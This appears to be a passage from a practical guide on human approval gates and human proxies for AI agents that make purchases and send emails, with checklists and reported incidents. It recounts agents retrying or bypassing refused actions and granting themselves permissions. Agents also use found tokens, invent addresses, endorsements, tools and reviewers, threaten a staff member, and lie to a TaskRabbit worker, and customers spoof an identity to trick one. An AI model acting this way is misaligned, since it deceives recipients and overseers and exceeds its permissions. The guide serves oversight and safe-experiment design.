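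The agent may also try to get around a refusal. OpenAI tested what its models do right after an automatic reviewer refuses a command. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5 per cent of runs, nearly always by trying something similar again. In 0.3 per cent it exploited a gap in the poorly configured reviewer. Astra made no such attempt. When the obstacle was an ordinary one in the environment, such as an "access denied" error, Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. Most of those situations had low stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its other safeguards. But an agent is likely to treat a vague error from an approval gate as another ordinary obstacle, so it is better if the message says that a person has refused the request and that the agent must not try another route.

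The approval gate's settings also need protection. In a simulation built from OpenAI employees' coding tasks, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. In another case, Astra found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. Such cases were rare, with 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks. A team can guard against both by keeping the gate's settings in an account the agent cannot access and by searching the agent's machine for passwords and tokens before the experiment starts.

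Telling the agent to ask for approval is still useful, because an agent that knows about the gate can prepare complete requests and plan around the wait. If the gate holds and records each action the agent attempts without asking, the team can also measure confirmation recall on its own tasks without risk to anyone outside the experiment.

### From proposal to execution

Say the agent proposes to buy 24 cartons of Chocomel. The gate first freezes the request by making a copy that the agent can't change. The copy has to include everything that will take effect: the seller, product, quantity, price, fees, total, delivery address and payment card. For an email, it has to include the sending address, every recipient (including anyone copied), the subject, the text and any attachments. If the email links to an online document, the agent could rewrite that document after approval, so the request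 should contain a copy of the document itself.

The software computes a hash, a short code that works as a fingerprint, from the frozen copy. Changing even one character of the copy produces a different hash.

The approver then has to see the frozen copy, not the agent's summary, which can contain mistakes. Operator reported the price of Fowler's eggs as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout page obscured some of the fees. An approver relying on that figure would have agreed to a purchase that cost $11.75 more. In one of OpenAI's published examples, Operator says it has drafted an email requesting a password reset and asks whether to send it. The draft is visible in a screenshot, but a user in a hurry could read only the question and approve the email without checking it. The agent's reasons are useful to an approver, but they belong in a separate field labeled as the agent's.

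Approval must apply to that one copy. The gate stores the decision with the request number, the hash, the approver's name and the time. A "yes" typed into a chat window isn't tied to a particular copy, so if two requests are waiting, it could refer to either. If the approver cuts an order from 48 cartons to 24, the software makes a new copy with a new hash, and the approval covers only that version. Just before acting, the software computes the hash again and stops if it doesn't match the approved one.

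The decision also has to come through a channel that only approvers can use. If the gate accepts the word "approved" in the shop's Slack channel, a customer can approve his own order, and the agent can approve it too.

Approvals should expire. An hour might suit a purchase, because prices and stock change, and a day might suit an email to a supplier. Some events should cancel an approval sooner. For example, if the supplier asks for no more messages while an approved email is waiting, that email must not be sent.

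Each approval should work only once. Suppose the software sends the order for 24 cartons and the connection drops before the seller's confirmation arrives. The software can't determine whether the order went through. If it tries again, the shop, which has room for about 30 cartons, may get 48. To prevent this, the gate marks the approval as used before it sends the order. Many payment services also accept a unique number with each request, which lets them recognise a repeat and ignore it. If a seller has no such feature, a person should check the order history before anyone tries again.

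Silence has to count as refusal. If nobody answers before the deadline, the gate rejects the request and reports the rejection to the agent, which shouldn't have to interpret a missing answer. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, summarised in OpenAI's card, Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81 per cent), but sometimes (27 per cent) it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. Refusing by default does mean that a request that arrives on Friday evening may lapse and leave the shop without milk on Monday, but adding a second approver for weekends is a better solution than counting an unread email as approval.

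### When the price or the recipient changes

Tying approval to exact content matters because the content can change between the decision and the action. Computer security researchers call this kind of fault "time of check to time of use", where a program checks something and then acts on it after it has changed.

A gate can catch price changes after approval by storing the approved total and comparing it with the total at checkout. Suppose an approver agrees to 24 cartons of chocolate milk at $2 each, $48 in all. By the time the order reaches the checkout, the seller has raised the price to $2.75 and added $9 for delivery, which makes $75. A gate that stored only "chocolate milk: approved" would let the $75 payment through instead of stopping and sending the approver a new request.

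Prices often change by small amounts, and requesting approval again for each change would waste everyone's attention. The approver can instead agree to a maximum, such as $52 including delivery, if the frozen request includes it. Some banks and card companies issue cards for a single purchase with a fixed limit. If the card's limit is $52, the issuer declines the $75 order even if the team's software has a fault. The limit needs to include fees. Fowler's eggs came with $18.24 in fees and tip, which was more than the eggs cost.

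A changed recipient can do more harm than a changed price, because the text still looks right. Suppose an approver reads a short, polite request for a quote, addressed to a dairy's sales desk, and approves it. If the approval covers only the text, the agent can send the same request to 40 dairies, and a clerk at each one has to deal with it. The agent might also replace the sales desk with the owner's personal address, which it found elsewhere, or copy somebody else in. The approver agreed only to contact one sales desk, whose job is to answer such requests. A mailing-list address needs particular care, because it looks like one recipient but may reach hundreds.

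### Leaving the card with a person

The strictest arrangement gives the agent no means of paying or sending messages. A human proxy holds the card and places the order. This protects against every failure described so far on the agent's side, including the lost instruction, the ignored refusal and the stray password. It also protects against bugs in the approval gate, because there may be no gate software.

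The proxy can still make errors, and the agent can still act in ways that don't require a card. An agent with unrestricted use of email could order 24 cartons on invoice, so the email account needs its own approval gate.

When purchases are rare, having the proxy place each order takes far less time than having an engineer build and test a software gate. Five orders a week at three minutes each take the proxy 15 minutes. At 200 emails a week, copying each one by hand takes hours and leads to copying mistakes, so a gate that sends the frozen text is faster and more accurate. Using a person with the card for purchases and a software gate for messages will suit many experiments.

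### Signed carts and signed limits

The team that runs a gate also controls its records, so a seller who disputes an order must rely on the team's account of what the approver agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, is meant to give the seller and the payment companies evidence they can check. It relies on digital signatures, which are codes computed from a document and a secret key. A signature lets others verify who signed the document and that nobody has altered it since.

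In the protocol's original design, when the buyer is present, the seller draws up a cart with the exact items and price, the buyer reviews and approves it, and the buyer's device signs it. If the price changes afterwards, the signature no longer matches. This works like the frozen request, except that the seller and the payment companies can check it too.

A buyer who will be absent signs limits beforehand, such as what the agent may buy, the maximum price and the deadline. The shop's team might sign "24 cartons of Chocomel, at most $50, before Friday" and let the agent choose when to buy. Nobody looks at the final cart, so the protection depends entirely on the limits. These limits serve the same purpose as the rule that lets the shop's agent reorder from its usual seller without asking, but the seller can see them.

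*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) explains why ordinary records are not enough. In its example, which resembles Fowler's egg purchase, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The retailer saw only that the agent had valid access to the account, which the user may have granted weeks earlier.

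AP2's records can show the limits a user approved and what information each company received. Luitel points out that they don't determine who bears the loss or how long each company must keep its evidence. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would generally require agents acting for users to keep records of their actions, but wouldn't expressly require evidence that links one company's records to another's.

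An unwanted purchase can also stay within the signed limits. If the team signed an approval for "chocolate milk, at most $50" and the agent buys $49 worth of a brand the team doesn't want, the record proves that the team allowed the purchase, which helps the seller and not the team. If the agent exceeds the limit, the record proves the breach, but the team, the agent's provider and the seller may still disagree about who should have stopped the order.

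In a live experiment, the team can settle part of this beforehand by deciding to bear such losses itself, since the seller never agreed to take part in a study. Luitel also proposes attaching one task reference to every request and including it in every company's records. The team can apply this idea by writing the request number from its proposal log into the order's reference field. It can then match a later charge to the request, the approver and the exact cart, even if the seller does not support AP2.

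## Checking a purchase or a message before approving it

The fields in a held request, such as the seller, quantity and price, don't show whether the storeroom is full or whether anyone wanted the item. For most of the checks below, the approver therefore has to open something else, such as the checkout page, the stock count or the customer's message. The team can save the approver time by having the agent attach links to these sources.

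### Purchases

1. Open the product page and check that the item matches the request in size and pack. "Chocomel, 24" could mean 24 cartons or 24 cases.
2. Compare the quantity with the stock count and recent sales.
3. Look up the seller without using the agent's link, and compare the name with past orders.
4. Read the total on the checkout page, including delivery, service fees, tax and any tip.
5. Compare the delivery address with the one in the team's own records.
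6. Look for recurring charges, such as a ticked subscription box or a free trial that renews.
7. Read the refund terms. If the seller takes nothing back, a mistake costs the full price.
8. Find out who asked for the purchase, and open the message in which they did.

An order can pass the first seven checks even if nobody has authorised it. Tekofsky reports that OpenAI's o3, which took part in AI Village until the staff removed it, regularly made up resources such as a budget. It also claimed to own another agent's account with the survey service Typeform, and said that the account needed an upgrade. An approver reviewing the upgrade would have seen a real product from a well-known seller. Only the last check would have revealed the problem, and only if the approver had looked beyond the agent's notes. o3 tended to write down plausible placeholder data and later treat it as real. Records that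 no agent wrote, such as a customer's Slack message or the team's budget sheet, are better evidence.

Suppose the shop has six cartons of Chocomel left, and its agent proposes ordering 24 more from a wholesaler the shop hasn't used before. The cartons cost $1.75 each and delivery costs $5.50, for a total of $47.50. Three customers have asked for the milk, the wholesaler is a real firm, and it refunds unopened cartons for 14 days.

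The approver finds two faults. The $1.75 price is for subscribers, and the cart contains an order that repeats every four weeks, or 13 times a year, at a yearly cost of $617.50. The delivery address is also wrong, because the agent has entered the accounts office, where the invoices go. The approver could correct the address and approve the order, but removing the subscription changes the price. A single delivery would cost $2.10 a carton, or $55.90 with delivery, while the usual seller charges $48. The approver therefore rejects the request and returns this reason:

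> A person has rejected this order. It repeats every four weeks, and nobody authorised a subscription. The address is our accounts office, not the shop. A single order from this seller would cost $55.90. Buy 24 cartons from the usual seller for $48 instead. That order needs no approval.

The last sentence matters because the shop still needs milk. An agent told only about the subscription might spend the afternoon looking for another wholesaler.

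### Messages

1. Find the address on the recipient's own website or in a message they sent.
2. State in one sentence why this recipient would want the message or has the job of answering it.
3. Mark every factual claim, and find a source for each that no agent wrote.
4. Check that the opening lines disclose that the sender is an AI system and name the organisation responsible for it.
5. List everything the message promises, and check that someone with the authority to do so has agreed to it.
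6. Check that a reply will reach a person, and that the message explains how to stop further contact.

If the approver can't complete either of the first two steps, checking the rest is pointless. For replies, software can do most of the first step. Nylas' *Restrict AI agent email recipients*, a guide from a company that sells email software, recommends taking the recipients from the original thread, not from the model. It also describes a dry run, which returns the recipient list without sending anything.

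Checking a claim against another agent's page is not enough. During a fundraiser in spring 2026, AI Village's agents believed for weeks that they had beaten the previous year's total. They had seen that total listed as $232 on one agent's page. *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, an AI Digest summary written by a Claude model, gives the true figure as $1,984. An approver who checked the claim "we have already beaten last year's record" against that page would have approved it.

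A message needs to disclose both that an AI wrote it and which organisation is behind the AI. AI Village's Christmas email to Rob Pike carried the name "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw comments from people outraged at Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment. Both agent emails that Schneier published disclosed that an AI had written them, but neither named a person or organisation behind it. One included a note that replies would reach the agent, so the recipient could complain only to the agent.

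Promises are easy to miss because they often look like routine wording. *Research Robots* reports that when AI Village asked its agents to run an experiment on people, GPT-5 drafted a survey that falsely promised payment and an ethics review board. Nobody outside saw that draft, but staff had to step in during the same goal to keep agents from misleading participants on both points. A team can fulfill a promise of payment by paying, but if it falsely claims that an ethics board has already reviewed the study, it can't make that true later.

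### What was wrong with the 300 emails

About 300 emails that AI Village's agents tried to send to charities and game journalists in 2025 are a hard test of these checks. Four Claude agents wrote them over two weeks to promote a benefits eligibility checker and a daily puzzle game. In November 2025, AI Village compared the emails with the agents' written reasoning, their memory files and what had happened, and found errors or inventions in the majority. "The majority" is a rough judgement, because the analysis gives examples of each kind of falsehood but no tally and no rule for what counted as one. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, though AI Village gives no exact number, and only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

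Heifer International, the only charity that answered, politely turned the benefits tool down in two separate replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a refusal showed the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. Over the following emails the agents exaggerated this until they were claiming that Heifer used the tool worldwide. Claude Opus 4.1 had both the refusal and the supposed validation in its memory file, and kept making the false claim.

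| What the agents wrote | What AI Village found | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses for most of the recipients | The agents had made them up. | Looking for the address on the recipient's website |
| Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally | Heifer had declined twice. | Opening Heifer's replies |
| Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed | Another agent, o3, had tested it. | Asking for Heifer's test results |
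| Other charities were about to adopt the tool | The agent had invented them. | Asking for a message from each charity |
| Teachers and healthcare organisations used the game, with testimonials and user numbers | The agents had invented the users, the quotations and the figures. | Opening the usage records and asking who gave each quotation |
| The sender had followed a journalist's channel "for years" | The whole project was less than eight months old. | Reading the sentence with the sender in mind |

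Checking the addresses would have stopped more emails than any other check, but it would have protected the fewest people because messages to invented addresses seldom reach anybody. The few dozen emails that did arrive had real addresses, so the approver would have needed the other checks to stop them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven accurate emails, but these could still have failed the second check because their recipients had not asked for them either.

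An approver has to check the claims in each email, however sincere the agent seems. Most of the agents in the puzzle-game campaign began accurately and started inventing things only after five to ten emails, so checking only the first few would have worked badly. Searching the agents' reasoning for signs of dishonesty would not have helped much either, because AI Village found no stated intention to deceive behind these emails. When its staff later reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning from across the project, they found 64 cases (about one per 1,700 summaries) in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so.

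### A draft with three faults

Suppose the shop's agent drafts a message asking a dairy for a quote. It took the sales desk's address from the dairy's contact page, where the dairy invites enquiries from shops, so the draft passes the first two checks.

> Hello, I manage a busy office shop that sells 200 cartons of chocolate milk a week. Could you quote a price for 40 cartons a week? We will place our first order on Monday. Our staff read all replies and will take you off our list if you ask. Best wishes, Sam

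The sales record shows 40 cartons a week, not 200. Nobody has agreed to order anything on Monday. And "Sam" is an AI system, which the clerk has no way of knowing, working for an organisation that the email doesn't name. The approver rejects the draft:

> A person has rejected this email. Do not send it by another route. We sell 40 cartons a week, so correct the figure in the email and in your notes. Ask only for a price, because nobody has agreed to an order. In the first sentence, say that you are an AI system and name our organisation. Do not sign with a human name. You may submit a new draft.

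The approver could have fixed the text in two minutes, but the figure of 200 is probably also in the agent's notes, as the Heifer claim was in Opus 4.1's notes. If the approver corrected the email without telling the agent, the figure would stay in the notes and the agent could repeat it to the next supplier. The agent's second draft corrects all three faults but asks for the price of 40 cartons "a month". This time the approver changes "month" to "week" and approves the email.

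### When to edit and when to reject

Editing suits small mistakes that the approver knows how to correct, such as a wrong word, an extra recipient or a quantity that won't fit in the storeroom. It gets the order or email out sooner. Rejecting is better if there is no good reason for the purchase or message, if the correction needs facts the approver doesn't have, or if the agent is likely to repeat the mistake. An approver who is rewriting whole paragraphs of an email should also reject it, since the recipient would otherwise see it described as written by an AI when most of the text is the approver's own.

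In the library that TanStack's *Tool Approval* documents, when an approver rejects a request, the model receives their reason as the result of the failed request. If the approver edits the request instead, their values replace the model's and the same code runs. The approval gate should return the edited version to the agent with a note that a person changed it. Otherwise, the agent may plan next week's stock around cartons that were not ordered.

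Editing also makes the agent's work look better than it was if the team keeps only the final versions. An approver who corrected all 300 of AI Village's emails and discarded the drafts would have protected the recipients but erased the evidence that the agents invent endorsements. The proposal log prevents this by keeping both versions, and the approver should add the reason for each change.

### Approval is not consent

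A message can pass all six checks even if its recipient never agreed to take part in a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that the forum had 3.8 million users and that the researchers posted about 1,700 comments from 34 accounts, 21 of which Reddit shadow-banned (hid from other users). The AI posed as a rape victim in some comments, and as a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter in others.

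The researchers told the forum's moderators that they had "manually reviewed each comment posted to ensure they were not harmful", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The invented identities got through because the reviewers were looking for harm, whereas a reviewer who also checked for truth and disclosure would have had to reject those comments. Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, acknowledged the review and still condemned the study, months before he criticised AI Village for sending emails without any review.

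The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) cites experts' warnings in its abstract that malicious actors could use AI models to manipulate public opinion. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The Decoder reports that AI comments tailored to the reader changed people's minds 18 per cent of the time and untailored ones 17 per cent, against about 3 per cent for human commenters. The university's ethics commission called the risks minimal and thought suppressing the findings would be disproportionate.

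Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, and denied that manipulating people without their consent was low-risk. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that people in a study must know about even its small risks, because they are providing a service. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University saw harm to the forum itself, because its members may no longer trust that they are arguing with people. A reviewer who reads comments one at a time can't catch that harm, because it comes from all the comments together.

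The Zurich researchers were right that people who know they are arguing with an AI may respond differently. That is a reason to ask an ethics committee to waive consent for a particular design, but the team did not keep to the design its committee had reviewed. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, explains that the committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to replies based on guesses about each user's age, race, gender, politics and location without seeking approval. The change gained them one percentage point. The researchers also did not follow recommendations the committee had made, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning*.

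The researchers could also have asked the moderators, who pointed to a list of studies they had helped with and said they were happy to work with researchers who approached them first. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. This method can't show whether a live reader changes her mind, but it avoids experimenting on people. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the Zurich researchers agreed not to publish the results and stopped using the data, while Reddit prepared legal demands.

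Whether a shop clerk is a research participant depends on what the team measures. A clerk who gets a genuine request for a quote from an AI that is identified as one is doing ordinary work, and the team probably doesn't need research consent. If the team varies the wording to see which version gets a discount, or analyses how clerks treat an AI customer, the clerk becomes a research participant. The approver should then reject even an email with no errors until an ethics committee has decided how the team will obtain consent or has waived consent for that design.

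## Having people carry out the agent's requests

No order is placed until a human proxy has opened the seller's website, found the product, filled the cart, typed the address and paid. The proxy also sees details along the way that the request leaves out. Someone who buys 24 cartons of chocolate milk by hand sees the product page, the delivery fee and the subscription option before paying, whereas an approver sees them only if they choose to look. This advantage probably fades as the proxy gets used to a site and clicks through it by habit.

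People also change requests in ways that software doesn't. If an order has no quantity, purchasing software returns an error, but a human proxy who reads "more Chocomel, please" picks a sensible number. The proxy will also see past a misspelt product name or a discontinued pack size and buy what the agent must have meant. This keeps the shop running, but the record lists the agent as the buyer even though the proxy made some of the decisions. When an approver edits a request on screen, both versions are saved, but a proxy can make the same change without writing anything down.

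### The staff behind Anthropic's first shop

In the first phase of Anthropic's shop, the agent depended on people at Andon Labs for anything that involved moving goods. According to its instructions, they could restock or inspect the machine for an hourly fee, and it could ask them questions for free.

Andon Labs also played the wholesalers, without the agent's knowledge. This spared real wholesalers from having to answer an AI's enquiries, but it gave the staff a much larger part in the experiment. A restocker who gets a vague request can ask which shelf, but a person playing a wholesaler has to invent the supplier's side of the deal, including what the goods cost, how soon they can arrive and whether haggling works. If the agent negotiates a good price, that may reflect the staff member's generosity rather than the agent's skill.

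A team that uses stand-ins like this should therefore decide beforehand how the stand-ins will answer, so that two people playing the same dairy at least give the same answers. For example, the stand-ins could quote prices from a real wholesaler's website and refuse every request for a discount.

### Three requests at Andon Labs' vending machines

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, which had taken in more than $14,000 from over 500 users. The agents chose the products, prices and suppliers. Staff could place orders and restock the machines on request, for a fee. Customers tried to trick the agents, usually several times a day at each site, and Andon Labs welcomed this as safety testing.

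Some customers talked the agent into reselling Apple MacBooks for $5 each by making a Slack profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee. They had found out that the software connecting the agents to Slack passed on only each user's name, so an agent couldn't tell apart two people with the same name. Nobody ordered the MacBooks, because the company still required a person to take the last step of every purchase.

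Andon Labs concedes that better foresight would easily have prevented this trick. Showing the agent an account number beside each name might have been enough. But nobody had foreseen the trick, which is why having a person at the last step was useful. This protection depends on the proxy checking who authorised a purchase instead of taking the agent's word for it. If the agent reports that a colleague has agreed to sell laptops for $5, the proxy should ask that colleague through some channel other than the Slack profile that made the offer. Andon Labs doesn't say what its own buyer noticed, so the case is better evidence for having purchases go through a person than for how well that person checks them.

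Having a human proxy make the purchases also doesn't protect a shop from losses that involve no purchase. Another agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The agent could do this without anyone's help because it didn't have to buy any goods. To prevent such losses, a team needs a separate limit on what the agent may promise customers.

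The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the email to MIT that failed human review after a customer pretended to have $1 million to spend on new language-processing algorithms. The email was addressed to the corporate partnerships office at MIT's computer science laboratory. It introduced the vending business as "a B2B services company" developing a service to connect university research with commercial users, mentioned a client, and asked for a meeting.

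The person who stopped the email acted as an approver, since the text was ready to send. Little in the draft looks wrong by itself, because the tone is professional and the recipient's job is to answer companies that want to license research. To see the problem, a reviewer had to know that the sender ran snack machines and that the client's million dollars did not exist. A proxy who saw only the finished email might have sent it, so whoever handles an agent's messages needs to see the conversation that led to them.

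An agent running on GPT-5 claimed to use a shopping tool that did not exist. When Axel, a member of Andon Labs' staff, asked how it was using Amazon, the agent said that an internal script logged in to the company's account, put the product in the cart and stopped at the "Place Your Order" button, which a person still had to click. When Axel questioned this, the agent gave the tool a name, listed its inputs and outputs, and said that each checkout link lasted 15 minutes. He told it that lying could lead to its replacement or a permanent shutdown. The agent offered to stop preparing carts "unless you re-enable that workflow" but never admitted that it had made the tool up.

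A person had to complete any purchase, so the script the agent invented put no money at risk by itself. But the agent misrepresented the work done before the person's click, claiming that the script saved the human reviewer from having to navigate Amazon. A proxy who believed this might have assumed that software had already selected the right product and address, and checked less carefully. The message in which the agent finally agreed to stop preparing carts was also a decent request to a proxy. It asked a card holder to order an Apple Watch, and gave the delivery address and the price before and after tax.

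Another of the company's agents invented human reviewers. When asked who made sure that prices were fair, it named four people on a pricing team, none of whom existed, and wrote that at least two of them reviewed every change. A team should use its own software and staff list to determine what safeguards it has, because an agent's description of them may be made up.

When Andon Labs reported the MacBook trick, it said it planned to keep a human in the loop for "high-stakes tool calls" until it was certain that the models and its own controls could withstand such attempts. It explained that finding every security flaw before deployment is hard.

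The company has since changed its emphasis. Its profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, *Andon Labs*, includes the line "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". The agent in its later San Francisco store has a corporate card, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). The MacBook case counts against such an absolute claim, because the required human step kept a successful deception from becoming an order. But a report on requests that people stopped can't settle whether the claim is right, because it doesn't count the bad requests that people let through.

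### What researchers did for GPT-4 in 2023

Testers had people carry out agents' requests before agents had reliable browsing tools. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to ARC Evals, a research group now called METR, which tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, and asks him to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. The worker asks whether it is a robot. The model replies that it has a vision impairment, and the worker provides the solution.

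That version doesn't mention the researcher, who did much of the work. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* later described the sequence in detail. The model had no browsing tool yet, so the researcher carried out its typed commands and sent back the contents of each page as text.

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Set the task of hiring a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs | The researchers, in the prompt |
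| Supply a TaskRabbit account, an email address, a false name and a debit card with $250 | The researchers |
| Describe the job, offer $20 and choose a worker | The model |
| Type, click and take screenshots | The researcher, on the model's commands |
| Think of asking the same worker to solve the CAPTCHA at login | The researcher, who replaced a line of the model's reasoning |
| Write that request | The model |
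| Deny being a robot and make up the vision impairment | The model |
| Type the denial into the chat and click Send | The researcher, on the model's commands |
| Choose five stars, write a review and add a 10 per cent tip | The model, through the researcher |
| End the run | The researcher |

The replaced line matters most for judging what the model could do. GPT-4 had written that it could delegate the CAPTCHA to another copy of itself, which would not have worked because no copy could see images either. The researcher replaced this with a statement that the model couldn't solve CAPTCHAs but its TaskRabbit worker could. The model returned to the chat only after that change. The researcher was also "fairly forgiving" when a command was ambiguous, and nobody can now tell how many commands real software would have rejected.

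ARC Evals wanted to explore abilities just beyond the model's reach, so it was willing to help when the model got stuck on something that seemed trivial. That is a fair aim, but a run with such help can't show that the model would have managed alone. This run also failed. The CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model submitted the worker's second solution, plausibly because working through a person was so slow.

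The model came up with the lie without being told to hide what it was, although the prompt had given it the name "Mary Brown" to use. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the episode, rightly points out that the researchers supplied the account and suggested hiring someone. It also calls the setting a tightly constrained sandbox, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that the worker was a real person on a public website who had not agreed to be in an experiment. Every message went through the researcher, so a person typed the lie and sent it to the worker.

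The group's rules were much stricter in its next study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), which tested four agents on 12 tasks each. The agents now had a browsing tool, and a person approved every action they took in it. Overseers gave no help when an agent got stuck, and they were told to stop a run if the agent was about to interact with someone who hadn't consented. One task involved stealing a student's password by email. The student had volunteered, and the overseers were to redirect any email to themselves and answer it according to written instructions.

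Overseers still replaced one kind of agent output, refusals on ethical grounds, with lines such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task". They did this ten times in the password run, for about 6 per cent of the agent's actions. Unlike the 2023 hint about the worker, the replacements never contained information about the task. Kinniment and colleagues also reported a repair to the browsing tool and the only intervention in 48 runs that fitted none of their categories. In that intervention, an agent had run into a CAPTCHA, and this time the overseer closed the browsing session without suggesting a way round it.

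The TaskRabbit worker carried out the agent's requests too, but he couldn't serve as a safeguard. Unlike a proxy on the research team, a hired worker may not know that an AI is asking or what the study is for, and may lose pay by refusing. *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, a post about Andon Labs' office agent, describes how the agent hired a man to assemble a gym, phoned him with instructions and watched him through a camera, without telling him that it was an AI or that it was watching. He had guessed from its voice that it was an AI and had no complaints, but the company intends to disclose both facts next time. When a team sorts an agent's actions, hiring someone belongs with the outbound actions that need approval.

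### One order, three proxies

A proxy's judgement has the clearest effect when a request has more than one reasonable reading. Suppose the shop has six cartons of Chocomel left, has room for about 30, and sells 40 a week. The usual seller offers six-packs and trays of 24 at $2 a carton. The last order was for one tray. The agent writes, "Please get two more packs of Chocomel, same as last time."

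| Proxy | How the proxy reads the request | Buys | Cost | Stock afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | The website calls the six-carton size a "pack", so the agent wants two of those. | 12 cartons | $24 | 18, enough for about three days |
| Joris | "Same as last time" means trays, and the agent wants two. | 48 cartons | $96 | 54, or 24 more than the storeroom holds |
| Mei | The agent can't want 48 cartons when there is room for only 24 more. | 24 cartons | $48 | 30, a full storeroom |

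All three have tried to do what the agent asked. If the log records only "Chocomel ordered", someone who studies the shop's accounts will conclude that the agent is timid with Ana, careless with Joris and good at managing stock with Mei, even though the model and the request were the same each time. Most shops would want to employ Mei, but she damages the experiment most, because her correction makes a poor request look like a good one.

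### Rules for proxies

1. Carry out the request as written, or refuse it and give the reason.
2. Never repair a request silently. If it is incomplete or can't be right, send it back.
3. Ask questions in writing, where the log will keep them, and don't suggest the answer.
4. Log every departure from the request, including those that the seller forces on you, such as a substituted brand.
5. Record the minutes you spend, on questions as well as on the task.

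Carrying out a request as written sometimes means buying something silly. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of a café agent that ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. A proxy who quietly left the eggs off the shopping list would have saved a little money but hidden the agent's mistake about its kitchen. The supplier loses nothing by selling eggs, so the proxy can buy them if the budget allows.

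The same agent often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order. These took up other people's time, which was also Willison's objection to the AI Village emails. A proxy can usually carry out a request if a mistake would harm only the experiment, but should refuse if it would harm a third party, and the agent's instruction is no excuse for going ahead. By this standard, the researcher in the GPT-4 run should have refused to send the denial.

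Written questions matter because agents also make up conversations with proxies. In March 2025, the agent in Anthropic's shop described discussing restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. No such person existed, and when an employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to look for other restocking services. If staff sometimes make agreements with the agent by phone or in an unrecorded chat, nobody can later tell whether the agent invented an agreement or somebody forgot to write it down.

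The wording of a question can also give the agent the answer, much as the replaced line gave GPT-4 the idea of going back to its worker. Asking "How many cartons do you want?" rather than "Do you mean 24 cartons, since the storeroom holds 30?" leaves the decision with the agent.

Recording the time people spend shows how much human work went into a result. The fee at Anthropic's shop covered physical labour, but questions were free, so the shop's accounts would not have shown an hour spent explaining things to the agent. Equipment can hide work in the same way. Anthropic reports that in the second phase it became much easier to make a profit on engraved tungsten cubes once Andon Labs had bought a laser etching machine and could do the lettering in-house. The team can also use the recorded times to decide when to change the arrangement. If a proxy spends two minutes buying milk and ten working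 out what the agent wanted, a form with a required field for the number of cartons will help more than a second proxy.

With these rules, the entry for the ambiguous order might read:

> The agent asked for "two more packs of Chocomel, same as last time". I asked how many cartons it wanted, and it answered 48. I refused because the storeroom has room for 24 more, and told the agent so. It then asked for 24. I bought one tray of 24 from the usual seller for $48. No departures from the final request. Three minutes on the order, six on questions. Mei

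The shop ends up with the same 24 cartons that Mei would have bought without asking. But the entry shows that the agent first requested 48, and that Mei told it about the storeroom.

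## How often approvers miss bad requests, and why

Andon Labs reported on the requests its staff stopped but did not give the share of bad requests they caught. To measure that share, researchers have to plant requests they know are bad and count how many the approvers refuse. Anthropic did this on a large scale with people approving a coding agent's commands.

### One dangerous command per session

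Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before running commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic reviewer the default for most individual and team customers and published a study in support of the change. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), a research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

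The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent). They caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent), and its rate did not fall in longer sessions.

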